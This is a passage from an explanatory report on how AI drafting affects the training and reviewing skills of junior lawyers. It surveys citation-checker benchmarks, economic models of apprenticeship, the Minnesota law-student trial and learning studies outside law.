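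Neither Yuvaraj nor the critic timed anyone, so the critic's claim that editing is faster than writing, even with verification, needs the same evidence the critic asked of Yuvaraj. The paradox seems most plausible for a court brief on an unfamiliar point, where every statement needs checking, and least plausible for a routine document that a lawyer knows well.

### What automated checkers catch

Citation checkers and second AI models could both lower V and raise d. According to Above the Law, Yuvaraj doubts that they solve the problem, because an automated checker may have the same weaknesses as the tool that wrote the draft. Liu and colleagues gave AI agents access to the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and had them look for errors planted in real briefs. The table compares the agent that caught the most errors, built on GPT-5, with the one that raised the fewest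 false alarms, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Caught: case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| Caught: name and citation belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Caught: altered quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Caught: case does not support the statement | 83% | 66% |
| Caught: wrong page number | 53% | 4% |
| Share of all flags that were correct | 41% | 76% |

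Some of the weaknesses come from the database. CourtListener often lacks page numbers, which commercial services hold, and searches of it failed to find 132 of the genuine citations in the test. The GPT-5 agent wrongly flagged a quarter of these, and a weaker model flagged two-thirds. A firm that connected its checker to a commercial database should get better results. It could also let the checker work longer, since more than a third of the GPT-5 misses that the researchers examined happened because the agent ran out of its thirty steps. Both models are older than the best now available, so these figures probably understate what a good checker can do. The agents also found more than ten slips made by the people who wrote the original briefs.

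In the earlier example of the memo on late deliveries, a checker like these would almost certainly catch the invented case and would probably question the misstated holding. It would not catch the missing waiver decision. Liu and colleagues planted every error in the text, so they did not measure how often checkers catch omissions. A second model prompted to argue for the supplier might do better, but a lawyer would still have to judge its objections.

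Professional rules also limit how much checking lawyers can hand over. According to Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship* (2026), the Law Society of Ontario's guidance requires a human to verify AI output independently of the tool that produced it. The columnist asks who that human will be if newcomers to the profession never did the underlying work. Checkers make this question more pressing in one respect, because they handle the errors a paralegal could have found and leave the reviewer with those that need legal judgment.

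### Why a firm may train too little

In the invented example, the skilled reviewer is worth $1,700 more per memo than the unskilled one, so training is valuable, but the firm that pays for it may not be the one that benefits. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to pay for general skills, meaning those useful to other employers, because a rival can hire the worker once she has them. Suppose a firm spends $300,000 to train an associate, who then produces $60,000 more a year for twenty years. The training is worth $1.2 million to the profession and its clients. If she leaves after three years, her firm has received at most $180,000, and less if it had to raise her pay to keep her that long.

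Law firms got around this by selling the associate's work while she learned. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, describes the arrangement in *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent. A firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. The fees covered her salary and let the firm keep her long enough for her to become useful. She accepted lower pay at first in return for learning.

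When AI does the work, the firm can no longer bill a client for the associate's hours, so it bears the full cost of training her. Much of that cost is partners' time. The Slaw columnist notes that firms have long neither paid for mentoring nor measured it.

A firm that cuts training saves money this year, but according to the columnist it may find five years later that a mid-level associate cannot run a file alone. By then some of the partners who made the decision will have retired. The firm might also expect to hire trained people from its competitors, which works only if enough competitors keep training them.

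### When juniors can still pay for training with work

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain mathematically. The junior cannot pay for training in advance, and nobody can hold her to a promise to pay later. She therefore works for less than the value of what she produces, which gives the senior a reason to stretch out the training. AI makes basic tasks nearly free, so a junior is worth something to the senior only once her knowledge exceeds the AI's. But AI can also make a fully trained person more productive, which leaves more worth learning.

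Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) uses a law firm to explain the model. With AI, associates start on more advanced work and bill more for it, but they finish training sooner, so partners profit from them for a shorter time. Training is profitable for partners if AI raises the value of a well-trained associate enough to make up for the shorter time.

The outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the constant e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, there is no such guarantee. Seniors have less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make the career unviable. For example, if AI alone does work worth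 $100 an hour and a trained lawyer using AI produces $300, the ratio is about 3 and the guarantee holds. If AI's own output rises to $150, the lawyer has to produce more than $408 to keep the ratio above e.

The exact figure is specific to the model and isn't a suitable hiring rule for firms. But the comparison behind it shows that better AI does not always undermine training. The prospects for training look best in fields where a trained lawyer adds a great deal to what AI can do, and worst for standard documents where she adds little.

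The result also assumes that juniors can compensate firms for training only with their work. Kellogg Insight suggests binding associates to a longer period at lower pay after training, or having the government offer grants or loans. Garicano proposes industry-wide consortia in which competitors share the cost, and cites Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs for certain certified training. Better law school preparation could also help if graduates arrived able to do more than AI can do alone. Large law firms may be better able to fund training than the model assumes. The Slaw columnist reports that some pay students five-figure sums to keep them from joining a competitor. These firms could in principle pay associates less and teach them more, though the first to do so might lose its recruits.

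### Who learns from whom, and when the shortage appears

Even if firms hire as many juniors as before, those juniors may learn from worse teachers. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices have no savings and cannot borrow, and wages cannot fall below zero.

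If an expert's work includes N routine tasks and machines do I of them, each working expert needs N − I novices. All novices find work and the best experts hire first, so the share of experts who take novices is 1/(N − I). If each expert needs five novices, the best fifth of experts train the whole next generation. If automation reduces that number to four, the best quarter train it, and some novices who would have learned from an expert in the top fifth now learn from a weaker one.

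Output rises immediately, because machines do the routine tasks better and more experts can produce. Growth can then slow, because the best experts pass their methods on to fewer people. No novice loses her job, so the problem would not show up in employment figures alone. Total welfare, counting future generations, can also fall. That result depends on the wage floor, because novices who could borrow against their future earnings could pay the best experts to keep taking them on.

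The slowdown depends on how many novices each expert can supervise. If AI lets a partner run two matters at once, with four associates on each, she trains eight people instead of five, and growth speeds up. New tasks for juniors have a similar effect, and checking AI drafts for a partner could be one of them. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but calls it preliminary.

But Ide's basic model gives Cline little support. In it, a novice learns equally well from any routine task she does beside an expert. An associate who reviewed AI drafts for an excellent partner would therefore learn as much as one who wrote drafts for the same partner. The danger is that associates lose contact with good lawyers, and it would remain even if drafting had no special value as training.

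*Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models when a shortage of seniors would appear. Firms in the model divide a fixed amount of work between juniors and seniors, and some juniors qualify as seniors each period. When AI makes workers much more productive, firms suddenly have more seniors than they need and stop hiring juniors. Later, as seniors leave with few people ready to replace them, firms hire juniors in large numbers, which can produce another surplus. People who entered the job market during the freeze become a "lost cohort" with fewer chances to work and learn, while the next cohort benefits from the shortage.

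In the long run, the number of juniors per senior depends only on how fast people leave and learn. Their equation for the supply of seniors implies that, once the system settles,

juniors per senior = D / [(1 − J) × Q]

where D is the share of seniors who leave each year, J is the share of juniors who leave, and Q is the chance that a junior acquires a senior's skills in a year. Productivity does not appear, so a purely productivity-raising AI changes the ratio only temporarily. If AI makes juniors learn faster, Q rises and firms permanently need fewer of them. Friebel and colleagues do not examine slower learning, but the same equation covers it. With 5% of seniors and 20% of juniors leaving each year, and a 10% chance of qualifying, there are about five juniors for every eight seniors. If juniors who mostly review AI drafts learned half as fast, the profession would need ten for every eight,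 just when AI was tempting firms to hire fewer.

### How better AI can reduce effort and skill

These models assume that juniors learn once they have the right job or teacher. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) makes learning depend on how hard people work. In the simplest version of its model, the input to a task is the sum of a person's effort, her skill and the AI's assistance, and she adds effort until more isn't worth the trouble. If a memo needs ten units of input and the lawyer's skill supplies four, she puts in four units of effort when the AI supplies two, but only one when it supplies five. The memo is equally good in both cases, but she learns less from it when she puts in less effort.

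Skill grows faster with effort and decays at a steady rate, so better AI leaves more people at low skill levels in the long run. Aouad and colleagues prove that average output can then fall, even though AI never reduces output at a given skill level. This requires skills to decay quickly and skill development to be more sensitive to AI than output is. If learning did not depend on effort, better AI would never cause this fall. The researchers expect the problem more with newly learned and advanced skills than with basic ones that people hardly forget. Users in the main model ignore the long-term effect on their skills, but average output can also fall when users consider it.

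A second result is that improving a tool that sometimes fails can lead to more bad work, even if no one loses skill. Suppose the time a lawyer needs to do a memo properly is worth a fifth as much as the memo, and she must decide whether to do the work before she knows whether the AI has succeeded. If the tool works 80% of the time, she does the work anyway and every memo is good. If it improves to 85%, her effort would rescue only fifteen memos in a hundred, so she stops, and those fifteen fail. Stopping makes sense if she bears the losses herself. In legal work the client bears much of them, so she may stop even when the effort would be worthwhile overall.

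This paradox disappears if she can fully adjust her effort after seeing the AI's draft. A lawyer can usually read a draft before deciding how much work it needs, but that helps only if she can tell a good draft from a bad one. The same tool could therefore benefit a firm with skilled reviewers and lower the quality of an unskilled reviewer's work.

Aouad and colleagues recommend remedial training and AI tools with deliberate obstacles that make people put in effort. One such obstacle would be to withhold the AI's memo until the associate has listed the issues herself. The Slaw columnist also recommends that juniors do a few slow assignments without AI in each rotation, "because the friction is the point". With either measure, a firm gives up some of this year's savings to train a reviewer who may be working for a competitor by the time she is good at reviewing.

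## Experiments with law students using AI

Four law professors at the University of Minnesota, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, ran a randomized trial in which some law students used AI at the first stage of a project. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (April 2026) reports that these students did better than the others at a later stage where nobody could use AI. Before the trial, the professors had registered a prediction of something like the opposite, that students who started with AI would understand the law less well and struggle when they had to work without it. Students should do worse in these ways if AI drafts lead people to put in less effort.

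The trial is the most direct evidence so far of how well law students do a task without AI. But it lasted only about three hours, and nobody tested whether the students could find errors planted in a draft.

### What the Minnesota students did

About a hundred second- and third-year law students took part in the experiment in fall 2025, with a financial incentive to do well. They played associates who had received an email from a partner about servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that still bind goods after a sale. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's blog post, quotes the instructions and time limits. The scores come from GIPA's *The evidence underneath* (2026), a review of research on AI in education.

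| Task | Time limit | Who used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo summarizing the law in five sources | 75 minutes | Half the students | AI users scored 60% higher |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions from memory | 10 minutes | Nobody | No detectable difference (averages of 3.86 and 3.88) |
| Write a second memo applying the law to new facts | 60 minutes | Nobody | Earlier AI users scored 24% higher |
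| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everyone | Weaker memos improved and stronger ones got worse |

The researchers randomly assigned some students to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first memo. Schwarcz explained on the American Arbitration Association podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that these students had to upload the sources and ask Gemini to work out the rule. They then had to read the sources themselves, check Gemini's answer, and ask it about anything that seemed unclear or incomplete. In effect, they spent the first task reviewing an AI draft, as an associate might with a legal research tool. The other students read the same sources and wrote their memos without AI.

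AI improved the first memos by 1.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), a very large effect for an experiment of this kind. The average student without AI ranked at the 25th percentile for quality and the average student with AI at the 71st, according to an article by the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. The memos written with AI contained no more hallucinations than those written without AI.

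### Why the early AI users did better later

When Bednar and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each student's first memo, the students who had used AI no longer did better on the second memo. Their advantage seems to have come from having a better first memo, and there was no sign that AI had improved their reasoning in any other way.

Suppose, for example, that every student with a strong first memo scores 10 on the second and every student with a weak one scores 6, whether or not they used AI. If 70% of the AI users and 30% of the other students wrote strong first memos, the AI users average 8.8 and the others 7.2, a lead of 22%. But among students with strong first memos, everyone scores 10, so the AI users have no lead.

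The AI users may have applied the law better in their second memos because they had better notes, even if they understood the law no better than the other students. Midwest Frontier AI reports that students could consult their first memos while writing the second, and Gemini had helped the AI users write theirs. When students had to answer from memory, the two groups scored the same. Schwarcz thinks the better first memos reflected a better understanding of the law, which the students kept when they lost access to AI, but the difference in notes is a simpler explanation.

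The two explanations have different consequences for legal practice. Schwarcz suggested on the American Arbitration Association podcast that AI could make junior lawyers better in oral argument and in meetings with clients and partners. That would follow if the AI users had understood more, but better notes would help much less when a judge asks an unexpected question. The multiple-choice test was the closest the trial came to that situation, and the AI users showed neither an advantage nor the disadvantage the researchers had feared. But with only six questions and about fifty students in each group, the test could easily have missed a true difference of nearly half a question in either direction.

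Adjusting for first memos is also less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups. A student who wrote an excellent first memo without AI is probably abler than one who wrote an equally good memo with it, so comparing the two could hide some further benefit from AI. The 24% advantage does not have this problem because it comes from comparing the randomly assigned groups, but the explanation for it is less certain.

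Students who began with an AI draft did at least as well afterward as those who began with a blank page. This result counts against Cline's view that a competent AI draft is worse for learning than no draft. However, the students with the AI draft had instructions to read the sources, check the draft and question it, which comes close to what Chi and Wylie would call constructive learning. Nobody tested what happens when a student accepts the draft without doing this.

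The AI users also didn't save much time. They took about 61 minutes on the first memo, roughly 12% less than the other students, who took about 69. Presumably much of the time they saved on writing went into reading and checking. A firm that wants the same benefit for its associates may have to accept a similarly small saving, even though it will be under pressure to save more time.

### Whether the other students had enough time

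A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, a blog post about the trial, objected that nobody should be surprised if people cannot fully absorb a set of legal materials and write a memo on them in 75 minutes. If the students without AI had to rush, the comparison would be unfair, and the researchers would have shown only that AI-assisted reading beats hurried reading.

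Schwarcz replied that the sources were 12 pages long, with fewer than 5,000 words, and that the memo only had to be about 750 words. The researchers had tested the time limit beforehand. They had no motive to make it too short, since they expected the students without AI to do better later. These students used 69.46 of their 75 minutes on average, which Schwarcz took as a sign that the limit was about right.

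The commenter replied that this average does not show whether students read as carefully as they normally would. Schwarcz agreed that the researchers could not tell how much time each student had spent reading and how much writing. He added that they had intended time to be a factor, because lawyers often work to tight deadlines, and that some students would no doubt have done better with more time.

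Schwarcz is right that the task was feasible. At 200 words a minute, a student could read everything once in 25 minutes and have 50 left to write a short memo. But the average of 69 minutes supports the commenter more than Schwarcz. An average so close to the limit suggests that many students used all or nearly all of their time. They may have had time to read the sources once and write, but not to reread a difficult case. The AI users had less writing to do and finished with more time left.

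The trial therefore shows that AI helped students working on an unfamiliar topic under a deadline, as junior lawyers often do. It does not show whether AI would still have helped if both groups had been given a whole day, enough time for the students without AI to reread the sources and rewrite their memos.

### Why strong memos got worse

In the last task, the students had twenty minutes to improve the second memo with Gemini. The researchers expected all the memos to improve and the weakest to gain the most. Instead, memos that had scored below average improved and those above average got worse. According to GIPA, the lowest scorer gained 1.91 points and the highest lost 8.08. Midwest Frontier AI notes that the students' overall ranking stayed the same while their scores moved closer together.

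Schwarcz stresses that his explanation is speculation. By then the students had been working hard for nearly three hours and had little time left. AI revision can subtly make a writer's words less precise or more repetitive. Writers easily overlook this in their own work because they know what they meant. Tired students may have accepted such changes without noticing the problems.

If that is right, it matters a good deal for the argument that drafting teaches people to review. The students who lost most had just shown that they understood the problem and had written the memo themselves, yet they failed to reject changes that made it worse. Their drafting skill evidently did not protect them when they had to review in a hurry.

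Some of the decline may be due to regression to the mean rather than AI, though. A memo's score partly reflects luck, such as a lenient grader or an argument the grader happened to like. The highest-scoring memos tend to have had good luck, which is unlikely to repeat when someone grades a new version, so their scores tend to fall. The lowest scores tend to rise for the same reason. Since everyone revised with AI, there was no comparison group to show how large this effect was. A future trial could measure it by having half the students revise without AI.

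Earlier experiments had also found that AI makes people's work more equal in quality. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave students law school exams with and without GPT-4, then the best available model. GPT-4 helped on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays, and the benefit depended heavily on the student's initial ability. According to GIPA, the strongest students lost up to twenty percentile points.

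*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported the first randomized trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. Sixty students each completed four tasks typical of a junior lawyer, including drafting a complaint and a contract between a homeowner and a house painter. GPT-4 made them much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where it did improve the work, the weakest students gained most. These results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old.

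The pattern weakened with better tools. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 127 upper-level students to work with Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Vincent AI is a legal research tool that looks up sources before it answers, and o1-preview was an early model that reasons step by step before answering. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work and raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with gains of 50% to 130% where the effect was statistically significant. Students using AI did especially well on persuasive letters and on analyzing complaints. o1-preview deepened their analysis, and Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations.

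On the podcast, Schwarcz said that these newer tools had helped everyone, including the strongest students. He therefore suspects that the losses in the Minnesota trial had more to do with revising finished work under pressure than with the quality of the model. This is plausible, since an AI tool can add less to a good memo than to a blank page, and its changes could make the memo worse.

According to GIPA, participants in the same trial found AI about equally helpful in all six tasks, although it had improved some of their work a great deal and had not helped at all with drafting a nondisclosure agreement. They also underrated o1-preview on the tasks where it helped most. If users can't tell which tasks a tool has helped with, their impressions are a poor basis for choosing the lighter verification that ABA Formal Opinion 512 allows. A firm would do better to have someone grade a sample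 of the work without knowing how it was produced.

### Reading a summary or reading the source

The Minnesota students who used AI had both a summary and the original sources, and other experiments suggest that the sources were important. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 law students read legal complaints to test the effects of AI-written summaries and of AI highlighting in the complaints themselves. Highlighting cut the time students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone did not improve speed or quality.

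In a smaller experiment, *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) randomly gave criminal justice undergraduates either an excerpt from a real court decision or an AI summary of it, and asked both groups the same questions. Students given the summary could not answer correctly or fully because it left out much of the case's detail and nuance. This is partly a result of the design, since students can hardly answer questions about details they never saw. But lawyers who read only a summary are in the same position, and they can't tell from it which missing details they need.

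These results are consistent with the Minnesota trial. AI helped readers when it directed them to the source or when they were told to check its answer against the source, but not when they read a summary instead of the source. The Minnesota sources were only 12 pages long, so participants could realistically check them. An associate with an AI memo based on forty cases will be much more tempted to read only the memo.

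### Who and what the Minnesota results cover

The students in the trial had already spent at least a year learning to read cases and construct arguments, mostly before they used AI for this work. As Schwarcz says, they are reasonable stand-ins for first- and second-year associates, but their results cannot show what happens to people who have relied on AI from the start. Schwarcz bans AI for first-year students. He believes they need to learn to question a rule, test it against hypothetical facts and argue the other side before they can use AI well, though he has no data to prove it.

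The trial also did not include experienced lawyers. Schwarcz expects them to benefit more from AI than juniors, because much of a senior lawyer's job is already to judge other people's drafts and say what is missing. He also expects them to lose less skill. He has not tested either prediction, mainly because paying a hundred lawyers for three hours of work would be expensive.

Schwarcz considers long-term loss of skill the biggest risk and says nobody has data on it yet. A student can learn the law of servitudes better with AI in one session but still be worse at learning an area of law by herself after three years of such sessions. He worries about this because his students will forget most of the rules he teaches and will need to be able to learn new ones. He also concedes that a differently designed experiment might have produced the result his team predicted. In Bloomberg Law's *University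 of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026), Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko called the evidence on deskilling "complicated" because a Cornell study found that students who used AI on a first task did worse and gave up sooner on later ones.

The tasks were also more self-contained than legal practice. The partner emailed the students all the relevant sources and told them to use nothing else, so no Minnesota student had to notice a missing authority, like the waiver decision in the supply contract example. Another commenter on Leiter Reports distinguished applying a framework that someone has already specified from constructing one, as a lawyer might when advising a client in a complicated and emotional dispute. The trial provides evidence only about applying a framework.

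In Law360's news report on the trial, *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz advises lawyers to use AI where they can assess and explain its reasoning, limit it to narrow parts of a project, and use it sparingly when tired or pressed for time. This is sensible advice for a partner, but a new associate often cannot assess the reasoning and seldom controls her deadlines.

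### How many errors reviewers catch

All these experiments measured the quality of students' writing or answers. To learn whether people can review, researchers need to give them documents with known faults and count how many the reviewers find. The closest thing to such a test in law concerns default judgments, which courts enter against defendants who never respond to a lawsuit.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County on cases brought by companies that buy old debts. Court staff must check that each file meets a list of legal requirements, such as a sworn declaration and proof of who has owned the debt. Law student assistants checked 188 files in which the court had granted judgment, with three working independently on each file. The researchers then recruited 66 other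 law students, trained them for 80 minutes, and gave each twelve files to review, with up to ten minutes per file. Half the students also saw an AI tool's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the file and links to the source pages.

The defects were real ones that the court had missed, not errors the researchers had planted. The table shows how many the students caught and how often they reported defects in files that had none.

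| Type of defect | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | False alarms without AI | False alarms with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should have prevented judgment | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 18% | 9% |
| Should have reduced the amount | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 7% | 9% |
| Should have required an amended complaint | 38 of 44 | 39 of 44 | 31% | 18% |

Students with AI were about a quarter faster and somewhat more accurate. For two of the three types of defect, the improvement came mostly from fewer false alarms, and students with AI caught only one more defect of each type. The exception was defects where the amount was wrong. The numbers are too small to conclude much about any single type. Students with AI caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that students without AI avoided, which is a sign of automation bias (following a machine when one should have trusted one's own judgment or the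 evidence instead).

Even beginners found most of the defects, many of which were things missing from the file. The checklist probably helped a lot, because a student who is asked whether the file proves each transfer of the debt does not need to think of that question herself. Students still had the most trouble with transfers. Of six files with gaps in the record of ownership, students caught three without AI and three with it. Worledge and colleagues note that this requirement takes more reasoning than the others, which mostly involve finding a fact in a long document. A memo on an unsettled point of law has no complete checklist, so reviewers are likely to miss more in it.

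The study also offers a rough comparison between beginners and experienced staff. In a sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court had rejected none on these grounds, although the researchers found that six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. The students did better, but they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per file, while the court's attorneys had no checklist and spend about four minutes per case. This suggests that a hurried expert can miss faults that a beginner with enough time and a good checklist would find.

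A study at the University of Wollongong in Australia suggests the same. In LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI*, the law lecturer Armin Alimardani describes encouraging students in an elective course to use AI for an assignment on autonomous vehicles, after training them to verify its output. Of the 72 students, 28 let him study their work. They rarely cited invented sources, but several cited real sources for claims those sources did not support. One wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas. The source made that claim only for shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

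Alimardani calls this "verification drift", in which people start out cautious but check less as they come to trust the polished text. He had no comparison group, and the students had volunteered their work, so he can't say how common it is or whether the training helped. Although he knew the subject, Alimardani himself overlooked several of the plausible errors when he first read the assignments. He found them only after spending several hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source.

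Older research on contracts assumed that senior lawyers were superior but didn't test this. According to Discover's *Robolawyers Are As Good As Humans, Say Researchers*, a team led by Lauren Martin at the legal software company Onit asked senior lawyers to identify the important issues in real procurement contracts, then had junior lawyers and AI models look for the same issues. The models did significantly better than the juniors. But the senior lawyers' answers were the standard, so the comparison could not show whether the seniors had missed anything.

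No published experiment appears to have compared how many planted errors lawyers with different amounts of experience catch in legal drafts. Researchers could give lawyers the 1,300 brief excerpts on which Liu and colleagues tested AI checkers, but they would need to add drafts with missing authorities, where experience should matter most.

Such an experiment would be affordable for a large firm or a bar association. If experienced lawyers caught 60% of errors and inexperienced ones 40%, and each lawyer reviewed a draft containing one error, researchers would need roughly a hundred lawyers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if each draft contained several errors. Paying two hundred lawyers $300 an hour for three hours would cost $180,000.

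Comparing experienced lawyers with beginners would not show whether drafting makes someone a better reviewer, because experienced lawyers have also read more cases, lost more motions and seen more deals go wrong. To isolate the effect of drafting, a law school could randomly assign students to spend a semester either writing memos or reviewing AI-written ones, with the same instructors and the same amount of feedback. At the end, both groups would review the same unfamiliar memos without using AI. The memos would cite invented cases, misstate holdings and omit relevant authorities.

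## Experiments on learning with AI outside law

Nobody has yet run a semester-long trial that compares drafting with reviewing for law students, but researchers in other fields have come closer. They had people write code, study a topic or solve problems with AI, then tested them without it. In some trials the AI users did worse on the test than people who had worked without AI throughout, and in others they did as well or better.

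### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could consult an AI assistant that saw their code and could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts behind the tasks.

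The AI users averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percentage points. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference may have been chance. Some of them spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant.

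The skill closest to legal review is debugging, or finding out what is wrong with a piece of code and why. The gap between the groups was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it needs confirmation. Their explanation is that both groups read a similar amount of code, but the programmers without AI made more errors and had to fix them.

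This is some of the best experimental support for Cline's view that people learn to spot mistakes by making them. But a program with an error often stops and displays a message, so the programmer knows at once that something is wrong. Nothing similar alerts the drafter of a memo that overlooks the waiver decision, so drafting one that nobody corrects may teach much less than writing code did here.

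Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted them by how they had used the assistant.

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
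| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI, so the AI group's lower average came entirely from the other twelve. The two highest scorers did roughly what a conscientious associate might do with an AI memo, though two people are too few to prove much. The lowest scores came from people who kept asking the AI to find their errors. If that pattern holds in larger groups, a firm that gives juniors an automated citation checker should have them check the draft themselves first.

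### Reviewing an agent's code

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to the choice between drafting and reviewing. The researchers had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some worked with an agent that edited their code directly, leaving them to write instructions and accept or reject the changes. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

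Students with the agent built better games in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Everyone then had twenty minutes to add features using only the limited chatbot. The agent users did slightly better because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. In the Minnesota trial, the AI users' later advantage also depended on a better first document.

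Students who reviewed changes more carefully understood the code better. Those who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted them automatically. The careful reviewers knew more about web programming beforehand, yet they still scored below the average of the students who wrote their own code. This suggests that even careful review teaches people less about a document than writing it does.

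However, the students did not have to review the code the way a lawyer should review a memo. Nobody asked them to look for errors or told them they would be questioned afterward, and some saw no reason to read the code because they could see that the game worked. They also answered from memory, which favors whoever wrote the code, whereas a lawyer can consult the memo while reviewing it. The result is therefore better evidence that an associate will struggle to explain an AI memo to a client than that she will miss an error in the next memo.

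Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar loss two days later. They analyzed 55 students who did three introductory programming tasks with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users scored higher on the tasks (89% against 69%) but recalled less about them immediately afterward (41% against 53%) and after 48 hours (39% against 52%). Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less initially.

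### Undergraduates who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool, and about two-thirds of that group used the ChatGPT account provided. Everyone took a short test without AI right afterward. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

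On the first test, students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than students without it, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Some of the initial gain may come from cheating, since students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the initial gain.

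The students who had AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, but they did not study for longer. An associate with an AI draft could likewise use the time she saved on writing to read the cases. Contractor and Reyes warn against assuming that students spend saved time this way outside the laboratory, where they have other uses for it. The same warning applies to law firms, which usually adopt AI to spend fewer hours on a matter.

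How long the benefits lasted seems to have depended on what students asked AI to do. Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the students' conversations with AI. About half of the AI users, some three dozen students, used AI as a tutor, for instance by asking it to explain concepts. About a third, or two dozen, had it write text for them. While AI was available, the second group's essays scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than those of students without AI. A week later, when the group wrote without AI, that lead had disappeared.

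The students who used AI as a tutor had little advantage on the first essay. Their advantage on the second was modest (0.22 standard deviations) and could be due to chance. On the later knowledge test, they led the students without AI by 0.29 standard deviations, and the students who had AI write for them led by 0.19. The groups are too small to show that these two leads really differ. Contractor and Reyes nevertheless conclude in an October revision that the gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write.

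In this trial, students who had AI write their essays missed a chance to learn more, but a week later they did no worse than students who had written theirs without AI.

### Giving up sooner

A reviewer looking for a missing case has to decide when to stop, because nothing in the draft shows when the search is complete. If using AI makes people give up sooner, even lawyers who know the law well could become worse at finding missing cases.

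Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three experiments (this Liu is not the one who tested citation checkers). They recruited 1,222 people online to solve fraction problems or answer reading questions. Some had an assistant that already had the answers, so they could ask for them. After about ten minutes, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

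| Experiment | Solved: AI removed | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: AI removed | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

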